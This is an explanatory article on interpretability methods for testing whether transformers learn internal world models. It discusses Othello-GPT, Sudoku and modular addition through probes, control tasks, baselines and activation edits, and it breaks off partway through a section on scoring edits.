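# Testing whether a transformer has learned an internal model of a mathematical structure: probes, patching and ablation

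## What it means for a transformer to have learned the structure behind its data

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. Almost all current language models, including ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. In training, the network receives part of a sequence and assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters to make the symbol that actually followed slightly more probable. Repeating this step many times produces networks that write fluent prose and working code.

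Training does not require the network to represent whatever produced the sequence. A newspaper report of a chess game describes a real game with pieces on squares, but the network is trained only to predict the next word, and it might do that well enough using a huge number of correlations among words. The extreme case is "Blockhead", the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that passes for intelligent by looking up each reply in a vast memorised table. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that evidence from inside the networks counts against comparing them to Blockhead, though they accept that networks also rely on many shallow shortcuts.

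The dispute is hard to settle for ordinary text because nobody can write down the full state of affairs behind a paragraph. Researchers therefore train small transformers on sequences generated by exact rules, such as the moves of a board game or sums in modular arithmetic. They can then compute the hidden facts behind every sequence and compare them with the numbers inside the network. To do this, they train probes, which are small classifiers that predict a chosen fact from those numbers. They also use interventions, in which they change the numbers during a run to see how the output changes.

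### How a transformer predicts the next token

The units of a sequence are *tokens*: words or pieces of words in a language model, single moves in a model of a game. The probability of a whole sequence is a product of next-token probabilities, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The network's job is to supply each factor on the right.

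A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. Each position then has a running vector, the *residual stream*, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. An *attention head* computes how much weight a position should give to itself and to each earlier position, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the residual stream. Only attention moves information between positions. The *MLP* works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. Each number the nonlinear function produces is the output of one *neuron*.

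Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this out as a sum. With hₗ for the residual stream after layer l,

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + (attention output of layer l) + (MLP output of layer l)

so the vector at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything that heads and MLPs have added on the way up. (The formula omits a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) Because the contributions add, an experimenter can delete one of them, or swap in another, and then let the rest of the network run on.

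After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at each position into one score, called a *logit*, for each possible next token. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities, so that a token with logit z has a probability proportional to e^z. An *activation* is the vector the network computes at a given layer and position. An eight-layer network that has processed twenty moves has an eight-by-twenty grid of activations to examine.

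### Two tasks with known rules

Othello is a two-player game, Black against White, on an eight-by-eight board. It starts with four discs in the centre, with Black on D4 and E5 and White on D5 and E4. A player places a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. All the discs caught this way flip to the player's colour. A placement that flips nothing is illegal.

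Two short games show what follows from the rule.

| Game | Move | Disc that flips | Black then holds | White then holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Black C5 | D5 | C5, D4, D5, E5 | E4 |
| | White C6 | D5 | C5, D4, E5 | C6, D5, E4 |
| | Black D6 | D5 | C5, D4, D5, D6, E5 | C6, E4 |
| Second | Black D6 | D5 | D4, D5, D6, E5 | E4 |
| | White C6 | D5 | D4, D6, E5 | C6, D5, E4 |
| | Black C5 | D5 | C5, D4, D5, D6, E5 | C6, E4 |

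Neither game includes a move on D5, yet the disc there changes colour three times, so finding its owner requires working through the moves and their effects. The list of moves determines the board, even for a network that receives only tokens such as C5, C6 and D6 and never a picture of a board. The two games also end in the same position, with White to move and exactly two legal replies, C4 and E6. The legal next moves depend only on the board and the side to move, not on the order in which the discs were placed.

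The *state* of a rule-governed system is the set of facts that determine what may come next. Many different histories can lead to the same state.

Addition modulo p is a much smaller case. The input is a pair of numbers between 0 and p − 1, and the answer is the remainder, or residue, when their sum is divided by p. With p = 7, there are 49 possible inputs but only seven residues. The pairs (5, 4), (6, 3), (1, 1) and four others all give 2. A transformer could easily memorise a table of 49 entries, so the first thing to check is its performance on pairs absent from training.

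### Othello-GPT and what its accuracy establishes

The most studied network of this kind is Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained to continue lists of Othello moves in *Emergent World Representations*. It has eight layers with eight attention heads each, and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four occupied at the start of the game. The token vectors began as random numbers, so nothing in the set-up indicated that C4 lies next to B4, or even that there was a board. The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves.

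Li and colleagues then tested the network on games outside the training set, checking at every step whether its highest-scoring move was legal. The move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy of the network. The error rate was 5.17% for a version trained on four-fifths of about 140,000 championship games, with the rest held back for validation. That version had far fewer games to learn from than the first network, and the players in them were choosing moves to win.

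The game tree is far too large for the network to have stored the games, and Li and colleagues also tested this directly. They removed every game that opens with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves, which cut a quarter of the tree. They then trained a new network on 20 million of the remaining games. Its error rate was 0.02% on test sequences it had never seen in training, so stored sequences cannot explain the result. Some of the board positions may still have been familiar, however. As the example above shows, the excluded sequence C5, C6, D6 ends in the same position as the permitted sequence D6, C6, C5. Li and colleagues note such overlaps and say they meant only to rule out memorised move lists, since the network never receives a board as input.

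A network could also pass the test by using other kinds of shortcuts. It might have learned thousands of *local rules*, which are condition-response pairs that each cover only part of the task. Each rule would link a few recent moves and a few occupied squares to a likely legal reply. The same small arrangements of discs occur in every branch of the game tree, so rules learned from games that open with D6 would carry over to games that open with C5. The test is also lenient, because only the top prediction counts. After C5, C6, D6, a network could give the legal move E6 a very low score and still pass by ranking C4 first. One would therefore expect high accuracy on random games from either a network that tracks the board or a good enough collection of local rules.

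### Defining a world model

Researchers often describe the better of these two possibilities as the network having a "world model". The phrase has no settled meaning, as *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out, and this causes much of the disagreement over results.

The simplest formal version is in Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* Their world model consists of a set of states Φ and a map φ that assigns a state to each input x. Data fit the world model if the output depends on the input only through the state:

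y = g(φ(x)) for some function g

In Othello, x is a list of moves, φ replays them to obtain the board and the side to move, and g returns the legal moves. In modular addition, φ maps a pair of numbers to the residue of their sum, and g returns that residue unchanged. A learner that has learned this structure should treat two inputs alike when they share a state, and should be able to treat them differently when they do not. Vafa and colleagues test both requirements behaviourally by fine-tuning a network on small new tasks.

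The formula describes the data but does not specify what happens inside the network. It also permits more than one choice of state, since different states may allow the same next moves. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) studied a network that predicts taxi routes through Manhattan. The 4,516 intersections on its map fall into 104 groups when sorted by which turns are legal. A network needs to identify only the group to name a legal turn, so good next-step predictions do not by themselves require the full state.

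Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, start from the inside instead. They refuse to infer a world model from perfect performance, because a program could play out tic-tac-toe flawlessly from a lookup table of move sequences, and it would be odd to credit the table with a model of the game. Their definition cuts the network in two at some layer. A first part, f₁, turns the input into activations, and a second part, f₂, turns activations into the output. For a game, where the move list fixes everything, the definition comes to this: the activations contain a world model if some simple function r recovers the state from them,

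r(f₁(x)) = φ(x)

"Simple" usually means linear, meaning a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. The restriction matters because a powerful enough r could itself replay the game. The map φ must also be simple, or at least something a person can describe. Otherwise one could take any readout and declare its output to be the state.

Two further conditions exclude trivial successes. The world model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function could extract it directly from the input. In Othello, whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the move list, as Li and colleagues noted in 2022, so a linear readout of occupancy from the activations would reveal very little. Who owns the disc is not a linear function of the move list. The world model counts as *emergent* only if no equally simple function could extract it from the output, since a network trained to output a fact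 will contain that fact by the end.

Modular addition is a poor test case by these standards. The two numbers are already in the input and the residue of their sum is in the output, so finding any of these in the middle of the network is not a discovery. The question worth asking is how the network computes the residue from the two numbers.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately leave out how the state changes, which is central to the concept in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines a world model as an internal predictive model of how an environment evolves and how that evolution depends on an agent's actions. In the notation above, this adds a transition function δ that maps a state s and a move m to the next state, with φ(x followed by m) = δ(φ(x), m). For a sequence model, the most useful definition of a *world model* is an internal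 representation of the state and of how it changes, which the network uses to make its predictions.

Philosophers arrived by a different argument at the requirement that a structure be used. On one family of theories, an internal structure represents something outside when the two have a *structural correspondence*, meaning that their elements can be paired so that the relations among one set match the relations among the other. A street map corresponds to a city in this way. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) stresses that such correspondences are easy to find. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might, by chance, mirror the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but nobody would conclude from this that the frog represents asteroids.

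The missing condition is exploitation, which Williams splits in two. Later processing must be causally sensitive to the internal relations, and the system's success at its task must depend on how well those relations match the outside structure. Slight differences in hue between neurons, for instance, might correspond to something in the environment, but the brain doesn't exploit them because none of its processes respond to hue. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, add that a representation must be capable of being wrong. This requirement is useful for Othello, because if the network's internal board has a black disc where the real board has a white one, its predictions should be wrong in the specific way that mistake implies.

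### Four claims and the tests that bear on them

"The network has learned a model of the game" can mean at least four different things. Each requires different evidence, and some can be true of a network without the others.

| Claim | What it means for Othello | Tests that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| The state is decodable | A simple readout recovers the board from the activations | Probes, with the same probe on an untrained network for comparison |
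| The model uses the state | A change to the internal board changes the predicted moves to match | Edits to the decoded state; patching and ablation of components |
| The model represents the transitions correctly everywhere | Every legal move on every reachable board leads to the right next board | Probes and predictions on rare games; different move lists that reach one board |
| The model computes the state by a particular algorithm | The network's intermediate steps match those of a stated procedure | Interventions on each intermediate quantity; analysis of the weights |

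Patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from a run on another input, and ablation removes a component's contribution altogether.

A probe can decode a state from a transformer's activations even if the model doesn't use that state to make its predictions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg illustrate this with a hypothetical case in which one part of the activations holds a perfect copy of the state, which a probe could read, but the later layers use only the other part. Because activations have hundreds of dimensions, even a linear probe will sometimes find information that plays no role in the predictions. Barez and colleagues therefore classify probing evidence as correlational until an intervention supports it.

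A network can use an internal state to varying degrees. The state may determine the whole output, a condition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call causal completeness and consider attainable for networks that do modular addition. More often, it determines one aspect of the output, or does so only for some inputs. They add that their equations should hold to a good approximation rather than exactly, and an approximate match is evidence for a world model that explains part of the behaviour. Local rules running alongside it may well produce the rest. Successful edits on a thousand ordinary positions therefore support the second claim for similar positions, but do not yet show what share of the predictions some other mechanism produces.

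The word "everywhere" makes the third claim the hardest to establish, because any finite set of tests leaves most of the game tree untested. The Manhattan network shows that this claim can fail even when the first two hold. Beckmann and colleagues could decode 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the network's encoded position, its next move usually suited the new intersection. They judged that the network had a genuine map by the philosophers' two conditions, correspondence and exploitation. The evidence on transitions was good but weaker. Given an intersection and a legal turn, a probe found the correct next intersection in 89.2% of cases that it had not trained on. Yet the network made an impossible turn in 8.5% of rides that were much longer than those in training. Beckmann and colleagues traced most of these errors to the network losing track of its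 position on a sound map. Errors on unusual inputs are therefore evidence that a network is unreliable, but they do not show that the state is missing or unused.

The fourth claim is about how the network computes the state. A person would work out the Othello board by replaying the game one move at a time, but Othello-GPT cannot do this for a long game. Information moves from one position in the sequence to the next only by passing up through the layers, so forty updates that each depend on the previous one would need about forty layers, and the network has eight. It must use a more parallel procedure, and many procedures would produce the same board. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says a world model should be abstract or compressed, and require little computation to use. A board representation built from many narrow rules might be decodable and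 causally effective without meeting that standard.

To test a claim about which algorithm a network uses, one has to specify the algorithm's intermediate steps in advance. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that presents two pairs of objects and asks whether the relation within each pair, "same" or "different", is the same for both pairs. An obvious procedure computes one yes-or-no value for each pair and then compares the two values. On their account, a network implements that procedure if parts of it can be matched to the two values so that interventions on the network and the procedure have the same effect. For example, changing the part that stands for the first pair from "same" to "different" must alter the network's answer exactly as the same change alters the procedure's answer. This must hold for every intervention the match covers. Earlier work by Geiger and others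 found such a match in a trained network, but only after rotating the activation space, since no fixed set of neurons stood for either value. It is difficult to decide how much redescription to allow, because a match means less when one may recombine the network's activations more freely before looking for it.

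## Training a probe and judging its accuracy

Decodability is the easiest of the four claims to test. Testing it also helps researchers test the others, because they must locate an internal board before they can edit it. Fitting a probe is routine, but interpreting its score is harder. A probe can succeed by computing a fact itself instead of reading it from the model's activations, or fail because the researchers chose the wrong fact to look for.

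### Fitting a probe

Researchers start by choosing a fact, a layer and a position in the input sequence. For a network trained on Othello, they might choose the contents of square D5, the sixth layer and the position of the latest move. They run the network on thousands of games, save the sixth-layer activation after every move, and replay each game with an ordinary Othello program to find out what D5 held. Each example consists of the activation's 512 numbers and a label of black, white or empty. They then train the probe to predict the label from the numbers, keeping the network's own parameters fixed.

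The simplest probe is linear:

p(x) = softmax(Wx)

Here x is the activation and W is a matrix with three rows of 512 weights, one row for each label. Multiplying a row by x gives that label's score, and softmax turns the three scores into probabilities, as it does at the network's output. Each row is a *direction* in activation space, since moving x along it raises the score for that label. The whole board takes 64 such matrices, with 98,304 weights in all.

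A two-layer probe puts a hidden layer in between:

p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

W₂ computes weighted sums of the activation, ReLU replaces any negative sum with zero, and W₁ combines the results into three scores. This kind of probe can detect combinations of features that no single weighted sum can express.

Researchers train either kind of probe to lower its cross-entropy, the average of −log p(correct label). They usually fit a new probe at each layer, because information missing from early layers may be present in later ones. They then measure accuracy on games not used in training. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) drew on 3.5 million games for training, used another 512 to decide when to stop, and tested on 1,000 more. Their linear probes converged after about 100,000 examples.

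### Othello: from black and white to mine and yours

Li and colleagues first trained linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. On the Othello-GPT trained on random games, the error rate stayed above 20% at every layer. The lowest error on an untrained copy with random parameters was 26.7%, so training seemed to have added little. With two-layer probes, the error on the trained network fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, compared with 26.2% for the untrained copy at that layer. Refitting the probes with 100 random seeds hardly changed these figures. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear form.

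That conclusion about the form depended on the labels. Nanda and colleagues again trained linear probes on the same network, but relabelled each disc as *mine* if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and *yours* if it belonged to the opponent. Accuracy rose to 99.6%.

The game C5, C6, D6 shows how different the two sets of labels are. The disc on D5 changes colour with every move, but its relative label is always "yours" because after each move it belongs to the opponent of the player about to move. The disc on D4 stays black, but its relative label switches after every move. Relative labels suit the task because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players.

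Absolute colour is the product of relative colour and turn, if one writes each of them as +1 or −1:

| Owner of the disc (r) | Player to move (s) | r × s | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine (+1) | Black (+1) | +1 | Black |
| Mine (+1) | White (−1) | −1 | White |
| Yours (−1) | Black (+1) | −1 | White |
| Yours (−1) | White (−1) | +1 | Black |

Suppose the activation contains r and s but not their product. A linear probe for black needs a score a·r + b·s + c that is positive in the two black rows and negative in the two white rows. Adding the conditions for the black rows gives 2c > 0, and adding those for the white rows gives 2c < 0, so no such weights exist. A two-layer probe needs only two hidden units, because ReLU(r + s) + ReLU(−r − s) equals 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. The 1.7% error was good evidence that the activations determine the board, but the probe itself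 had probably computed the colours from r and s.

The linear probes for absolute colour still scored well above chance, perhaps because they could recognise empty squares. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random would be right 76.5% of the time, which is close to what both teams found. The table gives the best accuracy at any layer.

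| Probe | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, untrained network | 73.3% | 37.0% |
| Linear, black/white/empty | 79.6% | 75.0% |
| Two-layer, black/white/empty | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | – | 99.6% |

The two baselines for an untrained network, 37% and 73.3%, are far apart. A probe that always answered "empty" would score about 53%, so the one that scored 37% had not even learned to guess the most common label. Nanda and colleagues don't explain the 37%, but it is close to the one in three expected from random guessing among three labels, so their probe may have failed to fit. The 73.3% baseline is safer to use, although it comes from absolute labels. Using it reduces the apparent effect of training from about 63 percentage points to about 26, which is still large.

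All these scores are per square. If errors on different squares were independent, a probe with 99.6% accuracy would get the whole board right only 77% of the time (0.996⁶⁴), and a probe with 98.3% accuracy would do so a third of the time. In practice the errors are unevenly spread. Li and colleagues found that their probes were less accurate for discs that had just changed or had stayed the same for a long time. Nanda and colleagues found that accuracy fell towards the end of the game.

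### Sudoku: rows, columns and boxes instead of cells

The choice of which fact to probe for mattered as much in Sudoku, a puzzle in which every row, column and three-by-three box of a nine-by-nine grid must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on solutions to 2.7 million puzzles. Each sequence lists the clues, a marker and then the steps of a solving program, including its guesses and its backtracking from wrong ones. Each placement, such as a 5 in row 1, column 1, is a single token. The trained network solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles.

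Kniazev and Fijalkow placed their probes at the marker, after the network has read all the clues and before it fills in any cell. They first trained 81 linear probes, each to predict the digit in one cell. Accuracy levelled off at 80%. By the standard of the early Othello work, this would have suggested that the network had no clean linear representation of the grid.

Kniazev and Fijalkow then trained 729 probes to predict whether a given digit was still allowed in a given cell. The probes were perfectly accurate in the middle layers. They compared the probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. For a given digit, the probes for two cells in the same row, column or box had a similarity of about 0.33. This rose to 0.65 for cells that shared two of these, such as a row and a box, and was close to zero for cells that shared none.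 The 729 directions therefore looked like sums of directions from a smaller set.

That smaller set consisted of 243 facts of the form "digit d is in this row", "in this column" or "in this box". Linear probes for these facts were perfectly accurate in the middle layers, even on a strict measure that counts a whole group of answers as wrong if any one is wrong.

The rules of Sudoku explain why one set of probes succeeded and another failed. A 5 can go in an empty cell if the cell's row, column and box contain no 5. With presence written as 1 and absence as 0, the three numbers must add up to zero, which a linear probe can check. The same facts do not determine what a cell contains, because its row, column and box may each have a 5 elsewhere while the cell holds a 2 or is empty. A network that stores the 243 facts therefore has enough information to choose a legal digit, but a linear probe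 cannot reliably recover the contents of each cell from them.

Kniazev and Fijalkow also tested whether the network uses these directions, by overwriting part of its activations. For 300 puzzles, they found the next cell to be filled and the digit d that belonged there. They then took the three probe directions for d in that cell's row, column and box, and replaced the activation's components along them with the values from one step later, when d was already in place:

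x′ = x + Σ (ŵ·x_later − ŵ·x) ŵ

The sum runs over the three directions ŵ, each scaled to length one. If the network relies on these directions, it should now treat d as already used and stop proposing it for that cell. Making this change at layer 4 lowered the logit for that placement by about 25, from an average of 16.8. The network's top prediction changed in 99% of the puzzles. In roughly three-quarters of them, the new prediction was a valid placement on the original grid, so the change had not simply scrambled the activations.

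The 99% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the top prediction also changed in at least 95% of puzzles when Kniazev and Fijalkow intervened at the earliest layers. Probes trained at those layers failed when applied to later ones, and the two concluded that the representation is absent from the earliest layers and appears only at layer 4. The drop in the logit is more informative, since it was between 9 and 15 at the three earliest points and between 19 and 25 after that. Kniazev and Fijalkow acknowledge that their causal evidence for these directions comes from only one type of intervention.

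The strict accuracy of the probes trained at the marker fell steadily towards zero on later steps of the solution. The threshold caused this drop, which could easily have been mistaken for the representation fading. A yes-or-no probe outputs yes when w·x + b is positive, and training had set b for grids that were still fairly empty. As the grid fills up, nearly every digit is present in nearly every row, column and box, so the threshold set in training is in the wrong place.

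To judge the direction w separately from the threshold b, they measured the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen case with the digit present gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case with it absent. The AUC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so b has no effect on it. For the middle layers, the AUC stayed at 1.0 throughout the solution.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

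A powerful probe can reach high accuracy on activations that contain little more than the raw input. Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe reads the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model, and labels each word with one of 45 tags, such as "noun" or "adjective".

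To build a *control task*, they kept the activations and the 45 tags but gave each word in the vocabulary a tag at random. If "dog" drew the tag for an adverb, it kept that tag in every sentence. Nothing about English connects a word with its random tag, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising the answer. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

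Selectivity was 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 for a linear probe and 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 for a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. Adding the hidden layer raised accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points and lowered selectivity by 21.5 points, so the higher accuracy is no evidence of a richer representation. With only ten hidden units, accuracy was 97.2% and selectivity rose to 16.6.

Selectivity can also differ between networks when probe accuracy is nearly the same. Linear probes scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network, but their selectivity was 31.4 and 20.6 respectively. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the untrained network relied much more on recognising individual words, which are harder to identify from ELMo's second layer.

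Random labels have to be assigned to each word, not to each example. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used random labels to check probes that predict the final multiple-choice answer of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, from its activations. A probe that learns which positions to attend to reached 88% accuracy, while a linear probe reached 32%. The same attention probe did no better than chance when trained on random labels, which the paper takes as a sign that the successful probe reads out information rather than computing the answer. But if every question gets its own random label, no probe can beat chance on new questions, however powerful it is, so the check can't show whether the probe computes the answer itself.

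Even a well-built control task mainly measures how much a probe can memorise. In Othello, the more pressing concern was that the probe might itself multiply ownership by turn, a small computation for which two hidden units are enough. A probe too small to memorise random labels could still do this.

Control tasks have met more general objections. Tiago Pimentel and others argued in 2020 that there is no real distinction between a representation that is rich in knowledge and a probe that learns the task. They proposed randomising the activations instead of the labels. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction by splitting the probe's cross-entropy into three parts:

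cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label T before observing the activation R, and it is fixed. I(T; R) is the information R carries about T. The last term measures how far the probe's predictions q fall short of p, the best predictions possible from R. The cross-entropy can be low because the activation is informative or because the probe has learned to use it well. Hewitt and Liang wanted to separate these two explanations.

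Zhu and Rudzicz also showed that the two kinds of control are almost equivalent in theory, but their experiments support this only weakly. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria ranged from 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. They point out that accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion agreed no better.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) reported a more damaging result in *Probing via Prompting*. If a control task measures only the probe, the score should not depend on which network supplies the activations. They ran the same control task on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and on a copy with random parameters. With the random copy, the accuracy of a two-layer probe fell from 69.6% to 45.7%, and that of a linear probe from 48.8% to 35.8%.

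They also tested a method without a separate probe, in which a learned prompt makes the network itself produce the tag. This method had the worst selectivity of the three. But on the untrained random network, it scored 13.1% on the real task, barely above the 12.6% from always choosing the most common tag, while the other two methods scored 39% and 48%. This suggests that it learns the least on its own, which contradicts the selectivity result.

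Reporting both controls makes sense because they can give different results. Barez and colleagues recommend using control tasks and the simplest probe that works, and reporting results across layers, random seeds and data splits. They also describe *minimum description length* probing, which scores a probe on its complexity as well as its accuracy. A fact then counts as more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can extract it.

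### Information already in the input

A probe may also succeed because the fact is easy to read from the input, as occupancy is in Othello. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after only the first layer's attention heads. Those heads only need to copy forward the list of squares already played.

One control is to train an equally simple classifier on the input and measure how much more accurate the probe on the activations is. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), which follows language models through training, requires one of its probes on moral content to beat a classifier based only on word frequencies by at least ten percentage points. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a model saw test questions during training. It requires a random-label control and a comparison with the best classifier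 that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of questions the probe has to tell apart.

Another control is an untrained copy of the network, which shows how well a probe can recover the fact after the input passes through random weights. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) describes linear probes on a transformer that designs molecules. The probes predicted drug-likeness with a score of 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one. Across 32,054 molecules, the trained network's lead was at most 0.036 on any property. Only the trained network could design good molecules, so training had clearly changed something that these probes could not detect.

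*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such comparisons should be formal statistical tests. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar effect in a language model with random parameters, where a simple probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. It proposes treating the randomised network as the null hypothesis, and suggests also comparing with partly trained networks and networks in which only one block has random weights.

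The Sudoku result needs this kind of check. Whether row 3 contains a 5 is a linear function of the clues, because it can be found by adding up the nine possible tokens that place a 5 in that row. A perfect linear probe for this fact at the marker would therefore not show that the network had learned it, under the definition of learning that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed. But the contents of a cell are just as easy to read from the clues, and probes for them were only 80% accurate. The network had evidently kept some of its input in a more accessible form than the rest. Kniazev and Fijalkow compare different probes and different layers, but not a trained network with an untrained one, so it is unclear how much of the pattern comes from training.

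### Common answers and repeated games

When one answer is much more common than the others, a probe can score high accuracy without decoding anything from the activations. Nanda and colleagues therefore used a stronger baseline than guessing that every square is empty. They took 60,000 games, found the most common label for each square at each point in the game, and guessed that label every time. This baseline uses no activations, and it scored 61.8%.

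The problem is worse for rare events. Nanda and colleagues also trained probes to detect which discs the latest move had flipped. If a move flips two discs out of 64 squares, a probe that always answers "not flipped" is right 97% of the time. They therefore reported the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of predicted flips that are real) and recall R (the share of real flips that the probe finds):

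F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A probe that never predicts a flip finds none of them, and gets zero. Theirs reached 97.1 out of 100.

Test examples that closely resemble the training examples can also inflate a probe's score. Successive positions in a game of Othello differ by only one new disc and a few flips, so the positions after moves 30 and 31 are nearly the same. Li and colleagues split their data at random by individual pairs of activation and square, so one game could supply both training and test examples. Nanda and colleagues avoided this by testing on separate games. The overlap probably made little difference to the Othello result, because the probes on the untrained network had the same advantage and still made errors on about a quarter of squares. Still, splitting by game takes no extra work and removes this source of doubt.

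### What a failed probe means

The Othello and Sudoku results both show that one can conclude little from a low probe score. *Excess Separability* notes, in reviewing earlier work, that a low score shows only that the fact is not linearly decodable at the chosen point in the network. The network may hold the same information in a different form. For modular addition, for example, the useful form is sines and cosines of the inputs.

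The natural terms for describing a representation are not always obvious. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron equal to the square of the distance between them. One could call this neuron a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity that Newton's law uses.

The remedy is to try other descriptions of the state, preferably ones suggested by what the network has to compute. But each extra attempt gives a probe another chance to fit by luck, the same problem as in the salmon experiment. Luck can't plausibly explain 99.6% accuracy on 1,000 new games. If a long search improves accuracy by only a few points, researchers need to check the result on fresh test data. Ideally, they would also edit the network's activations along the probe's direction to see whether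 the network's output changes as expected.

### Comparing seven networks without board labels

Every result so far depends on labels that a person chose. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, see this as a weakness of the whole approach. They argue that probes can pick up spurious correlations, and that using a separate probe for each square doesn't measure how the squares are arranged relative to one another. Li and colleagues had plotted their probes' weight vectors to look at this arrangement, and found a shape resembling the board's grid. But even the probes for the untrained network produced a jumbled version of it.

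Yuan and Søgaard instead compared networks with each other. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello games, from GPT-2 to seven-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They then fed the same games to pairs of networks, collected the activations F₁ and F₂ from the final layers, and looked for a linear map W that makes WF₁ as close as possible to F₂. If both networks represent the game similarly, a single W should map F₁ closely onto F₂.

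They found the map W in two ways, neither of which uses board labels. The supervised version uses information about which activations come from the same point in the same game. The unsupervised version does not use this information. It trains a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish mapped activations from genuine ones, and adjusts W until the discriminator can't. It then refines W using the closest matches.

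The cosine similarity between the aligned activations ranged from 69% to 93% with the supervised method and from 73% to 97% with the unsupervised one. The "up to 99% accuracy" mentioned in the paper's abstract does not appear among these scores. The paper also compares the network's vectors for individual squares. In the examples it illustrates, the square whose vector was closest to that of the predicted move was one of its neighbours on the board. Separate probes for each square do not measure this kind of spatial relation.

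These results make it less likely that the structure in Othello networks comes from the researchers' labels, but they are weaker evidence that the structure is a board. Two networks given the same moves could have similar activations because both encode the latest move or the length of the game, and no alignment score is reported for a pair of untrained networks. The aligned networks were also trained on only 20,000 games each, and between 27% and 38% of their top predictions on random games were illegal, so networks can have similar activations before they reliably predict legal moves. Training mine/yours/empty probes on the same networks would show whether their shared structure includes the position of the discs.

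## Editing the decoded state and watching the predictions

A decodable fact may have no effect on the predictions, and the simplest case comes at the very end of the network. Suppose a probe computes its score for a fact as w·x, and the network's final matrix computes the logit for some move as u·x. Leaving layer normalisation aside, adding a multiple α of the probe's direction w to the activation x has these effects:

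probe score: w·x becomes w·x + α(w·w)

logit: u·x becomes u·x + α(u·w)

Editing the state along the probe's direction always changes the probe's score, but it changes the logit only if that direction overlaps with the logit's direction, meaning their dot product u·w is not zero. A probe direction without this overlap may hold a fact that attention heads copied forward along with other information, or one that only earlier layers used.

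To test whether the network uses its representation of the board, researchers change one tile in that representation, leave the list of moves alone, and compare the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. For example, after the Othello moves C5, C6, D6, White has discs on C6 and E4 and can play C4 or E6. If the disc on C6 were black, White could also play B7, which would trap the black discs on C6 and D5 between B7 and E4. If the network uses its representation, it should start to predict B7 after an edit to C6, even though its input is still the same three moves.

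### Counting the errors

To score an edit, Li and colleagues count the legal moves on the altered board, N, and take the network's N highest-scoring moves. They then add up the false positives (illegal moves in the top N) and the false negatives (legal moves missing from it). Both lists have N entries, so every illegal move that gets in pushes a legal one out:

errors = 2 × (N − number of legal moves in the top N)

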